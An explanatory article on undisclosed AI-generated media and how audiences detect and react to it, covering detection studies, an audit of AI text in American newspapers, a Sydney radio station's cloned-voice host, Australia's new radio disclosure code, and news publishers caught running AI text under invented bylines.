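# Undisclosed AI-generated media: what happens to trust when audiences find out

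## What undisclosed AI media is and how often people notice it

Undisclosed AI media is text, speech, music or imagery made wholly or largely by an artificial intelligence (AI) system and presented without disclosure where people expect a human maker. An automatic announcement at a bus stop does not count, because people don't expect a human to be behind it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made it cheap to produce fluent prose on request, and other systems do much the same for voices, songs and pictures. Known cases include a radio host in Sydney, news articles under human names and a band on Spotify.

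Cases differ in who hides what from whom, and the difference matters for trust. A publisher may conceal its own use of AI, as when a station airs a synthetic voice and lets listeners assume it is a human presenter. In other cases a contributor deceives the publisher, as when a freelancer or guest columnist submits AI text as their own work without the editor knowing. Any anger at the publisher is then about poor checking rather than lying. Sometimes the AI use is light or disputed. A writer may have had a model polish a draft, or may deny using one at all, and people disagree about whether there was anything to disclose.

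There is no agreed limit to what counts as light use of AI. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) separate a text's prose from its ideas, since a person can supply the ideas while a model writes the words, or the other way round. They count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including texts in their most lightly edited set, where the model changed a median of 2% of the words. AI detectors are software that estimates how likely it is that AI made a text, image or recording. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies the label "AI-assisted" only once the editing passes a threshold. The same article can therefore count as AI writing under one definition and human writing under another, even when everyone is honest about how it was made.

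Audiences can learn about AI use through self-disclosure or exposure. In self-disclosure, the maker or publisher says that AI was used, before or while the audience sees or hears the work. In exposure, someone else reveals it, usually afterwards. The evidence may be a leak, a detector's score or provenance data (information in or attached to a file that records how the file was made). Suspicion is an audience member's belief, without confirmation, that AI was involved.

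Trust also comes in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Message credibility is how accurate, authentic and believable people find a piece of content. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) measured part of it by asking people to rate each news fragment on a slider from 0 (certainly fake) to 100 (certainly legitimate). Source trust is how honest and reliable people find the person or organisation behind the content. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) asked readers how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that "The author seems honest and genuine." Its trustworthiness scale combines three statements about the author with one about the post, so a low total doesn't show whether readers doubted the writer or the text. Many scales in this field have the same problem.

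The disclosure penalty is the drop in ratings when researchers tell people that the same content is AI-made. The exposure penalty is the drop in trust in a source when others reveal its AI use, and it may be larger than the disclosure penalty. Spillover is a change in trust in content or sources that were not themselves exposed.

### Telling AI text from human text

Most readers do about as well as chance when asked to tell AI text from human text. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites six experiments, published in 2023, in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time. Later studies have mostly found the same. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and the first months of 2026, which yielded 34 accuracy estimates. Accuracy was clearly above chance in all three estimates for voices, three of seven for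 images, and only two of 24 for text.

That last figure slightly understates how well people did. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of raters rather than the number of judgments, so a study with very few raters could not count as a success however accurate they were. One such study was not counted even though its two admissions raters spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. The general finding for untrained readers still holds.

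Joos and colleagues published the most recent test, which used newer models, in November 2026. They took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3 4B, rework them under four prompts. Each of 214 LinkedIn users then saw one original and three reworked posts, without labels, and later judged whether each was entirely human-written. Accuracy was 49%, and readers who were unsure assumed a human had written the post. Because three in four posts were altered, that assumption lowered their accuracy, so the figure reflects a default as much as a lack of skill. The models were also only reworking a person's draft, which is presumably harder to spot than a post written from scratch.

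In the same experiment, reworking by AI made no detectable difference to trust ratings on average. But the prompt that raised ratings most also included an instruction to add an idea that was not in the original post. Joos and colleagues point out that readers found this invented, uncheckable material more trustworthy and transparent.

Two other 2026 results deserve less weight. Loth and colleagues found that participants could not tell news text by six models from human text, but the models were old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral) and about 98% of the fragments were machine-generated, which leaves few human ones for comparison. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people rating at least five fragments each would give more than 5,000 judgments, but it reports 2,318. By contrast, Lancaster University's *Text editions*, an online test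 with AI-written and human-written reviews, had recorded 7,066 scored responses by 20 July 2026, with a mean of 9.71 out of 15. That is about 65%, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to accuse a writer of using AI.

People who regularly write with language models recognize AI text much more often than people who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by humans or AI, and to explain each verdict in a paragraph. Half the articles were AI-written. Four readers who rarely or never wrote with language models identified 56.7% of the GPT-4o articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, and their confidence averaged 4 out of 5. Five readers who regularly used such models for writing or editing identified 92.7%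 of the same AI articles and misjudged about 4% of the human ones. Across 300 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, the majority vote of these five was wrong once. They had no training for the task and no feedback on their answers.

The readers' written explanations give some idea of how they decided. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected humans to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, when humans actually make more. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused ("testament", "crucial") and noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

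This result should be read with caution because it comes from only five people, who were not chosen at random. The researchers found one near-perfect reader among their first five, then recruited four more with a similar background, all of whom also did well. The majority vote also hides the fact that one of the final five caught only 16.7% of the o1-pro articles, and none of those where the model had instructions to sound human. All these models date from 2024. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use AI to answer paid surveys, offers a hint that alert readers still do well. Its human raters suspected AI use in 17.9% of the responses, and other checks also flagged 80% of the participants they suspected. The paper's explanation is that few of the participants who used AI tried to hide it.

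By December 2026, the best AI models could recognise AI prose about as well as specialised detectors when Desai and colleagues gave them a single text and a plain question. GPT-4o, from 2024, had scored 55% on a smaller sample, about the same as ordinary readers. Readers who suspect a text is AI-generated no longer need training in spotting AI prose, but they do need access to a good chatbot and have to think of asking it.

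### Whether it occurs to anyone to ask

People are told what to look for in tests like these but not in daily life, which could greatly affect how often they notice AI. In one small study in Ramos's review, 21 women exchanged messages with a partner who was sometimes a chatbot. Their accuracy was 85% when they knew in advance that the partner might be AI, and 52% when they did not.

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) designed an experiment around that gap. In November 2024 they asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application from a nanny, a cover letter for an analyst's job, or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT-4o had written all four. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, another that Alex had generated the whole message with a chatbot and changed nothing,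 and a third that it could be either. They told the last group nothing about AI, as with ordinary email.

Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, among them "sincere" and "trustworthy", from 1 to 7. This is source trust, not message credibility. Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings and averaged them, so that zero marks the middle of the whole sample:

| What participants knew about the email | Mean impression of Alex |
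|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI rated Alex about the same as people who knew a human wrote the email. The difference between the top two rows is well within chance.

The third row allows a rough estimate of how suspicious people become once someone raises the possibility. Suppose that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted mix of the two certain ones, with the weight equal to the probability they give to AI. Writing H, A and U for the mean impressions in the human, AI and uncertain groups, that probability is

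p = (U − H) / (A − H)

which comes to about 19%. So even after a prompt, readers thought a human author about four times as likely as a chatbot. The same sum for the group that heard nothing gives roughly zero. Meanwhile 46% of the participants said they had used a chatbot within the past two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else.

Zhu and Molnar inferred from the ratings whether participants suspected AI, rather than asking them outright, and that inference can be wrong. They note that a reader might have wondered about AI but given Alex the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation does more harm than a little naivety. Alex was also imaginary, and nothing depended on the answer. The ratings do show that any suspicion people had did not lower their opinion of the sender.

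Greater familiarity with AI does not seem to have changed this much. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment that Zhu and Molnar ran seven months later with 654 new participants. It used a social media post, a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, and the results were the same. People who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect others of doing so.

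The two studies measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the one from the five freelancers. The freelancers knew that some of the articles came from AI and had to judge each one. Zhu and Molnar's heavy users had no such task, and people who can recognize AI writing may not think to check for it. Using a chatbot every other day is also different from editing its prose for a living. Vigilance may vary by setting as well. In The Conversation's *Most People Do Not Realize* (2026), Molnar suggests that people in academia may already be hypervigilant.

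In some settings, people suspect AI use without being prompted. In early 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and had a language model score how strongly each reviewer alleged AI authorship. By that score, 4.4% of the reviews made the allegation. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category, including gardening. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Others cited evidence that readers can notice without recognizing AI prose by its style, such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Because Dibia sampled the most visible criticism rather than typical readers, 4.4% is, if anything, too high an estimate of how often readers suspect AI.

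### An audit of American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI-generated text these newspapers publish. The researchers started from 6,175 newspaper web addresses and kept the 1,528 papers they could reach that had a working news feed. From 15 June to 15 September 2025, they checked the feeds about twice a week, downloading up to 50 recent articles from each paper, and ended with 186,507 articles.

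Each article then went through version 2 of Pangram, which splits a text into segments, scores each one and gives the whole text a label. "Mixed" means that some segments look human-written and others look AI-generated. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, for a total of 9.1%, or about 17,000 articles.

Two of the researchers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, wrote the technical report on Pangram, so the checks on the detector matter. In one check, Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have been writing with ChatGPT. That false-alarm rate of 0.1% is far too low to produce the 9.1%. In another, the team ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and GPTZero agreed on 392. Even if GPTZero were right about all the rest, most of the flagged articles would stand. Neither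 program can show how AI was used, so a mixed label might mean that a model tidied a paragraph or that it wrote half the story.

AI use was much higher at small papers. Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 had 1.7% of their articles flagged, compared with 9.3% for the others. Weather stories were often flagged, and so were articles in languages other than English, at 31%.

Large papers had a good record except on their opinion pages. The researchers compared opinion pieces and news articles published the same summer in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 4.56% of the opinion pieces, 6.4 times the 0.71% rate for news. Most of the flagged pieces were mixed, and most were by occasional contributors, including politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. The AI text seems to have come from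 outside the papers, although a flag cannot show whether the contributor hid its use or the editor never asked.

The audit also found a likely case of a publisher concealing its own AI use. It labeled every article from an outlet called *Argonaut* as AI, and the researchers could find no trace of the staff. Another reporter's apparently human-written article contained a quotation that appeared to be AI-made and was probably supplied by the person quoted, which a newsroom policy on reporters' own use of AI would not catch.

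Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) checked flagged articles by hand to see whether they disclosed AI use. The conference version of their paper reports five disclosures in 100 articles. They later extended the check to 200 articles, each from a different newspaper, and found seven that disclosed AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. Their lack of disclosure may be due less to a decision to deceive readers than to nobody having decided whether to disclose.

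### The cases that come to light

Combining the two figures gives roughly 16,000 articles with detectable AI text published in three months without disclosure, though this estimate is rough because the hand check covered one article per newspaper. Only a tiny fraction of these articles can have caused public controversy. Books look similar. Dibia cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels in which titles with substantial AI text reached the top sales ranks, and none of them disclosed it.

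The known incidents are therefore a selected sample. They include only AI use that somebody noticed, which tends to be careless and probably differs from use that nobody noticed. When Russell and colleagues checked facts in 100 articles labelled as AI, 41 contained at least one fabricated or false claim, compared with 5 of 100 articles labelled as human. Invented quotations and non-existent authors prompt people to investigate. In these cases, the audience learns about the AI and the error or fake biography at the same time. If trust then falls, researchers cannot tell from the incident alone which discovery caused it.

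Outrage is over-represented for a similar reason, since reporters had little to write about when an audience found out and didn't mind. It is also impossible to work out the odds of being caught from a list of people who were. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who learns what, but their senders are imaginary and the stakes are small.

The selection may also weaken over time, since text stays in archives where anyone can test it later. An article whose AI origin no reader noticed in 2025 can still cause a scandal when someone checks it. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol at $27.

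## A Sydney radio station's AI host

CADA is a Sydney youth station that plays hip hop and R&B and belongs to ARN, one of Australia's largest radio companies. It reaches people over the air, on digital radio and through the iHeartRadio app. In November 2024 it launched *Workdays with Thy*, a four-hour weekday music show that started at 11am and was hosted by a synthetic voice. For about six months ARN did not mention on air or on its website that the host was synthetic, as the Sydney Morning Herald reported in *Thy has been on the radio for six months*.

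ARN made the voice with software from ElevenLabs, which can copy a person's voice from recordings and use it to read text aloud. The voice belonged to a woman who worked in ARN's finance department. ElevenLabs, which promotes the show on its website, says she consented and the clone was live within an hour of the samples being uploaded. Reports differ on who wrote the script. According to the trade site radioinfo, AI generated the content of each voice break as well as the sound. *'Tokenistic and backwards'* (Lee, 2025), an article in the trade publication Mediaweek, refers to four men reportedly behind the script. Both accounts could be true if the men were prompting a language model.

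The Australian Financial Review reported that the show reached at least 72,000 people, and The Verge repeated that figure in *Australian radio station AI DJ Workdays with Thy*. ElevenLabs gives a figure of around 160,000 for the whole station.

### Who noticed

Accounts conflict over who discovered that the host was AI. The subheading of The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months* says listeners questioned the host's identity, but the article credits Stephanie Coombes, a Sydney journalist. Coombes raised the question in April 2025 in The Carpet's newsletter *Meet Thy*, which opens with a tip-off about the station. radioinfo reports that there had been "internal whispers" about the show for a while. None of these reports identifies a listener who worked it out alone. The exposure seems to have started with people in the industry, and a journalist then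 made it public.

Most of the clues concerned Thy's background rather than the voice. Thy had no surname, biography or social media accounts, which is odd for a young presenter whose bargaining power depends on a following. The one photograph of Thy appeared only on two company websites. ARN had not announced the hiring, although radio companies publicise almost every appointment. Several people Coombes asked had neither heard of this colleague nor found the name on the staff intranet.

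Coombes then listened to the show. Thy did not speak that Friday or in archived broadcasts from the previous fortnight. In earlier episodes, a rather mechanical female voice announced the coming songs shortly before the hour, without giving a name. On two consecutive days it introduced "old school" tracks, one by Beyoncé and one by David Guetta. Coombes isolated the two clips, and the phrase "old school" sounded identical in both.

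That suggested the voice was AI-generated but did not prove it, since a station can also reuse a recording of a human. Coombes allowed for a slim chance that Thy was a shy person who disliked social media. After publication, a source told Coombes that AI had produced the voice tracks, and ARN then confirmed it.

Six months without a public complaint is weak evidence that the clone was very convincing. A few seconds of song titles each hour gave listeners far less to judge than an interview or a joke would, and they had come for the music. Unlike the participants in the voice tests that Ramos reviewed, CADA's listeners also had no reason to wonder whether the host was human.

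### A real colleague's voice

In its statement to the trade press, ARN admitted the cloning but did not apologise or explain why listeners had not been told. It said it had been "trialling AI audio tools on CADA using the voice of Thy", whom it described as a team member, and that broadcasters around the world were exploring the same thing. It added that the trial had "reinforced the unique value that personalities bring" to radio. Fayed Tohme, who led the project, described the method as "No mic, no studio, just code and vibes" in a LinkedIn post that has since disappeared, and wrote that Thy "sounds real" and has fans.

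Teresa Lim, vice president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, made the most forceful objections. Lim told Mediaweek that people "have been deceived into thinking it's a real person", and called for a public apology and a disclaimer every time the voice aired. Lim also disputed that this was a small pilot, because it had run in secret for six months.

A second objection concerned race. Coombes had looked through the hosts on nine ARN stations and found only one who did not appear to be white, Thy. This raised the question of whether the company had invented an Asian woman instead of hiring one. Lim, who is Asian Australian, called the choice tokenistic and said that colleagues in the Asian broadcasting community were horrified. Coombes estimated that paying a person to do the job would have cost about A$35,000.

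ARN said it had not invented anyone. It told Mediaweek that Thy was the employee's real name, that the photograph was of her, and that she was "very much involved in this trial". Coombes had heard from a source that the employee went by another name. Mediaweek knew her name but chose not to print it, so the contradiction remains unresolved. Even if ARN's account was accurate, listeners who believed that an Asian Australian woman had a daily slot on a Sydney station were mistaken, because the employee lent her voice and picture but did not present the show.

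Lim questioned whether the employee, as a finance worker, could give informed consent to voice cloning, and whether she had signed a waiver. ARN did not tell Mediaweek whether it had paid her. A company with a clone can also make it say things that the voice's owner would refuse to say. "She's basically a puppet," Lim said, and unlike a human host, the clone could not walk away. Lim had recorded many advertisements for ARN and did not know whether those recordings had gone into ElevenLabs too. Radio Today's *It's going to change everything* sums up what Lim and others want for voice professionals as consent, control and compensation.

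Telling listeners about the AI would have addressed the deception, but not these other complaints. Even when a voice clone is labelled, the person whose voice it copies can go unpaid, and the clone can still replace someone. ARN had recently made dozens of people redundant, and radioinfo found the remaining staff worried that cheaper voice clones would take their jobs. ElevenLabs says of ARN, "They're not replacing people." A forum thread called *Cada* quotes a report in The Australian that ARN had asked members of its listener panel whether they would miss its presenters if an artificial voice replaced them. This evidence is second-hand, and asking the question does not show that ARN had decided to replace its presenters.

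The usage policy of ElevenLabs, ARN's supplier, requires organisations that use its services to power AI agents to tell users they are interacting with AI, according to the text radioinfo quotes. It is debatable whether a one-way broadcast counts as interaction, but the policy did not lead ARN to put a notice on the show's page.

### The audience afterwards

The available ratings show no loss of audience, but they cover the whole station, and none gives before-and-after figures for the show itself. They mostly report cumulative audience, the number of different people who tune in over a period.

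CADA had more than 150,000 listeners in Sydney by May 2024, months before Thy went on air, according to radioinfo. In the last survey before the exposure, the station gained 14,000 listeners and had its second-best Sydney result ever, according to WorldDAB, an industry body for digital radio (*CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney*, 2025). The next survey with an available result ran from 27 April to 5 July 2025, after the story had broken, and WorldDAB described CADA as the clear leader among Sydney's digital stations (*CADA top, Nova Jamz and Brisbane goes country*, 2025).

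By November the station's audience was 151,000. WorldDAB's *New heights for CADA in Sydney* (2025) mentions gains in listening to "the AI voice clone Thy across mornings and afternoons", but gives no number. So the voice was still on air seven months after the scandal and a year after the launch, even though the trial's stated lesson was the value of real personalities. In mid-2026 the audience passed 160,000, though WorldDAB's *CADA, smooth and ABC Sport the DAB+ winners* (2026) attributes that growth to weekends and a breakfast show with another host.

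These figures rule out a mass departure, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. If a tenth of Thy's 72,000 listeners had stopped listening to CADA altogether, the loss would have been about 7,000 people, half the rise that the station recorded in a single survey before the news broke. Someone who gave up the workday show but kept listening at weekends would still count towards the cumulative figure. No one seems to have measured how many listeners heard about the clone, or whether those who did trusted CADA less. The documented anger came mainly from journalists, voice actors and staff, who had more at stake than casual listeners.

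A later experiment gives some idea of how ordinary listeners react. In May and June 2026 the research firm Crowd React Media played a station promotion or a Mother's Day reminder to 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45. Each heard either a human or an AI version without being told which. Radio Online's *Study: Listeners Struggle to Spot AI Voiceovers* (2026) reports nearly identical ratings for the two, including on authenticity. The researchers then revealed what each person had heard. Radio Ink's *Study: Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air* gives the results:

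| Voice they had heard | Felt more favourable after the reveal | Felt less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48% | 4% |
| AI | 25% | 20% |

Most people who had heard the AI voice did not change their minds, and those whose opinion of it improved slightly outnumbered those whose opinion worsened. The gap between the two groups comes largely from the credit that listeners gave to a real person. So an AI voice may earn a station less goodwill than a human would, even if few people are angry. But participants had heard only one short clip and had no history with the speaker. Listeners could react quite differently on discovering that a voice they have heard every weekday for months is AI-generated. An Australian survey by the ADM+S Centre, a university research centre, suggests that people may be more concerned when synthetic speech is undisclosed or when they had believed that a communication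 came from a human.

### The disclosure rule

ARN had no legal duty to tell listeners about Thy in 2025. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting, had no rule against AI in broadcast content and showed no clear sign of planning one for presenters. In April 2025, while the radio industry was revising its code of practice, ACMA (2025) published a list of issues it thought the new code should address. Generative AI appears on that list only as a source of online misinformation that newsrooms might repeat.

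The finished code nevertheless has a section on synthetic hosts. News coverage, such as Dudley-Nicholson's *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh* for the news agency AAP, linked the section to CADA. ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* does not name the station and says only that listeners want more transparency. The scandal probably helped bring about the section, but neither document shows how much.

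Australian broadcasters write their own codes, which become enforceable once ACMA registers them. Before registering a code, ACMA must be satisfied that it offers appropriate safeguards, that most providers in the sector endorse it and that the public has had a chance to comment. ACMA registered this code on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It was the first Australian broadcasting code with a provision on AI transparency.

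When a programme "is hosted by a synthetic voice generated by artificial intelligence", Section 11 of Commercial Radio & Audio's *Commercial Radio Code of Practice* (2026) requires the station to "provide appropriate transparency of such fact". The duty covers news programmes and any other programme scheduled at least once a month. It would apply to a show like Thy's, and ARN could not avoid it by pointing to the real employee, because the duty depends on whether AI generated the voice.

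Stations can comply by disclosing the AI during the episode or a later one, on a website or social media channel, or in any other way they consider appropriate. A sentence on CADA's show page could be enough, although someone listening in a car wouldn't see it. That is much less than the on-air disclaimer Lim wanted.

Section 11 exempts weather, traffic reports, advertisements and music, so a station can play a song by an AI band without disclosing that it is AI. It does not cover one-off entertainment specials or human presenters reading AI-written scripts. The code does not specify how much an AI voice has to do to count as hosting, which could matter for a show where it speaks for only a few seconds an hour. Section 11 also does not address the consent or pay of the person whose voice a station clones. Simon Kennedy, president of the voice actors' association, told AAP that the change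 was "not close to good enough" and asked for legislation.

The code's biggest gap may be online listening. The code covers broadcasts but not the same programmes streamed online, such as on CADA's iHeartRadio stream, because ACMA's powers over codes do not extend to online services. In 2024, 31% of Australians aged 25 to 54 listened to AM, FM or digital radio online in a given week, up from 15% in 2021. ACMA has asked stations to extend the safeguards to their streams voluntarily and warned that new regulation may follow if they do not.

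Enforcement relies heavily on complaints. A listener must have heard the programme broadcast in Australia and must write to the station, by letter or online form, within 30 days. The station should normally reply within 30 business days, or 45 if it needs to investigate, and a dissatisfied listener can then go to ACMA. The deadline is not much of an obstacle for a daily show, since each episode starts a new 30 days. A bigger obstacle is that someone must first suspect that the voice is AI-generated, which apparently no listener did publicly in Thy's case. The code also excuses trivial failures, reasonable mistakes and reasonable reliance on information from someone else.

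A breach does not necessarily lead straight to a fine. For example, after ARN's *Kyle & Jackie O Show* repeatedly breached the decency rules, ACMA imposed extra licence conditions for five years, according to its *New broadcasting rules for Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees* (2026). Breaking those conditions could lead to civil penalties or the loss of a licence.

As of early December 2026, there were no known findings that a station had breached the AI rule. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the rule is recent and undisclosed AI voices are hard to spot. The code now requires Commercial Radio & Audio, the industry body, to publish an annual summary of complaints, which should at least show whether listeners are complaining under the rule.

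## News publishers caught running AI text under human names

ARN knew from the start that its presenter was a voice clone. A news publisher that runs AI text under a human name may likewise have arranged it, or a supplier or freelancer may have fooled the publisher. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of incidents in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes many cases of both kinds. The technology site CNET used AI to draft articles in 2022, and Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, later did so on a far larger scale. In 2023 Sports Illustrated carried product reviews under the names of people who did not exist, and its publisher blamed a business partner. In the best-known cases of 2025, freelancers passed off AI text as their own work.

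| Publisher | What gave it away | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| CNET, January 2023 | A notice that appeared on clicking the byline | An online marketer, then the online magazine Futurism |
| Sports Illustrated, November 2023 | A reviewer's portrait on sale at a site for AI headshots | Futurism |
| Chicago Sun-Times and Philadelphia Inquirer, May 2025 | Recommended books that did not exist | No name on record in Tobitt's list |
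| Wired, May 2025 | A freelancer's unusual request for payment | Wired |
| Business Insider, August 2025 | People in the essays whom nobody could trace | An editor elsewhere, then Press Gazette |
| Crikey, March 2026 | The writing itself | A professor of AI |
| Brown Brothers Media, September 2026 | Invented experts, and a chatbot's reply left in an article | Futurism |

The inquiry at Crikey was the only one prompted by the style of the prose. This fits with research in which most readers do badly at spotting AI text.

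Payment can expose invented writers, because a language model can generate a biography and an article but not a bank account in the writer's name. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an AI-written opinion column. Its editor, Kevin Edwards, had noticed nothing unusual in the column, but became suspicious when the name on the invoice did not match the byline. The writer's social media links then turned out to be dead and the portrait AI-generated.

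Most of the readers on Tobitt's list already knew the subject, which gave them a reason to question the text that other readers would not have had. Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed that the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar had got the plot of his own novel wrong. A New York Times reader recognised details in a book review from an earlier review in The Guardian, and the Times reviewer admitted that an AI tool had put them there.

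### Publishers that used AI themselves

CNET published short explainers on personal finance, such as "What Is Compound Interest?", under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers who clicked on the byline learned that "automation technology" had generated the article and that an editor had fact-checked it, according to The Swaddle's *CNET Was Quietly Publishing AI‑Authored Articles*. The marketer Gael Breton drew attention to this on Twitter. CNET had technically disclosed its use of AI, but only to readers who clicked, and the visible byline suggested a team of employees. Gizmodo pointed out that a CNET reporter had written a month earlier that ChatGPT "definitely can't do the job of a journalist".

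CNET's account of the articles changed over the following weeks. It first described about 75 articles as an experiment to see whether AI could help busy reporters and editors, in a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *CNET Is Experimenting With an AI Assist. Here’s Why*. Editors also said the articles were strictly reviewed before publication. Futurism then found several mistakes, and The Desk questioned in *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors* whether anyone had actually reviewed the stories. When Vice asked about a long correction to one of them, CNET replied in an unsigned email that "humans make mistakes, too".

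On 25 January 2023, CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, published the results of a full audit. CNET had corrected 41 of the 77 AI-drafted stories. Guglielmo said a small number had needed substantial correction, while others had minor faults such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. CNET had also replaced unoriginal phrases in a handful of stories (Roush, 2023, *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories*). More than half is a poor result for articles an editor had supposedly fact-checked, but there is no figure for comparison from CNET's human-written explainers, which do not seem to have had the same audit.

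CNET paused the tool, changed the byline to "CNET Money" and made the AI notice easier to see. In the same weeks, its owner, the marketing company Red Ventures, reworked the software to check more carefully for plagiarism and to score each text for its likeness to AI writing. MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process* quotes an editor at Red Ventures telling staff that the scores would help ensure the content "still reads human-like" and did not get tagged as AI. The company was thus making its AI text harder to recognise, though the editor may have been thinking more of search engines than of readers.

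Futurism found the portrait of a Sports Illustrated product reviewer for sale on a website of AI-generated headshots. The reviewer's biography described a life spent largely outdoors. Two of Futurism's sources said that AI had produced content as well as portraits. Arena Group, which published the magazine, denied that the articles were AI-generated. It had licensed them from AdVon Commerce, a company that produces shopping content, and AdVon had assured it that humans wrote and edited everything. Arena conceded that AdVon had used false names, supposedly to protect the writers' privacy, and it deleted the reviews and ended the partnership.

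Later evidence counts against AdVon's assurance. Futurism obtained a training video in which an AdVon manager opens a list of the best yoga mats on the company's publishing system. The byline is Damon Ward, one of the invented Sports Illustrated reviewers, and the article's source is listed as "AI", according to the passage quoted on downes.ca. The list may never have run in Sports Illustrated, because AdVon used the same invented writers for several publications. AdVon may therefore have deceived Arena about the text. Arena had relied on AdVon's word about both the text and the reviewers, but it was still responsible for what it told readers about the reviewers.

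Brown Brothers Media published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across its network, according to Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. Former insiders told them that the company had dismissed a large share of its writers in favour of AI. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, founded the company in the early 2020s around their own blogs, and it bought more websites as it automated more of the work, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*. Its purchases included VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily, a space news site more than thirty years old.

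Many of the bylines named people who did not exist. Space Daily had a "Dr. Katherine Chen", supposedly with fifteen years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and a "Dr. James Whitfield", supposedly of the European Space Agency. Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that the European agency had no record of Whitfield and that NASA's website does not mention Chen. One Space Daily article from April 2026 opened with a chatbot's statement that it had found its sources and would now write the piece with four or five links. Even a careless editor would probably have caught that, so it is fair evidence that nobody read the article before it was published.

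The company admitted to Futurism that until May 2026 its publications had used bylines that did not identify real people, some with false credentials, and said, "That was wrong." It said it had stopped the practice in May and begun correcting or removing old articles. Tangermann dates the mass deletions to after Futurism began asking questions. Both accounts could be right, since the investigation took months, but the timing determines whether the company was reforming itself or hiding evidence.

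Brown Brothers defended its use of AI, saying that the tools now helped with research and drafting, that human editors approved each article, and that its editorial policies disclosed all this. Futurism found that the sites still seemed to be publishing wholly AI-generated articles, now under names such as "VegOut Editorial Team". Some were personal essays, even though the byline named a team rather than a person. The disclosure on a policy page was even further from the articles than CNET's notice was.

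Other publishers have described such practices as a test, much as ARN described its voice clone as a trial. In June 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT found AI-generated journalist profiles on sites belonging to Ventures Media, which publishes Elle, Marie Claire and Forbes in Belgium. An executive called it a limited test by the technical team and said that editors had not reviewed the articles. However, one invented writer, "Claire De Wilde", was credited with almost half of that year's articles at Marie Claire Belgique. The articles now carry a notice saying that editors reviewed and edited them, which contradicts the executive's account unless the review happened later.

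A publisher can also misuse a real name. Cleveland.com ran a story under the byline of Kaitlin Durbin, a Cleveland reporter who was on honeymoon at the time. Durbin discovered it in September 2026. The site said it had added the name in error and reassigned the story to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools.

### Publishers that contributors deceived

Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, compiled the summer reading list of May 2025 with an AI agent for King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst. King Features sold the supplement containing the list to a handful of American newspapers, including the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer. Apparently neither Buscaglia, King Features nor the newspapers checked whether the books existed.

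King Features said that Buscaglia had not disclosed the use of AI, which its policy forbids, and ended its relationship with him. Buscaglia accepted the blame and regretted that the Sun-Times and King Features were "taking the shrapnel". The Inquirer's editor called the use of AI a serious breach of the paper's policies and promised better vetting of supplements. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition. It admitted that its editors had not reviewed the supplement and that the paper had not told readers it came from outside.

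That last admission shows that the Sun-Times was partly at fault. The paper did not know about the AI, but it had let readers assume that its own staff chose the books. Under its new policy, outside material must meet the paper's editorial standards and be clearly labeled with its source.

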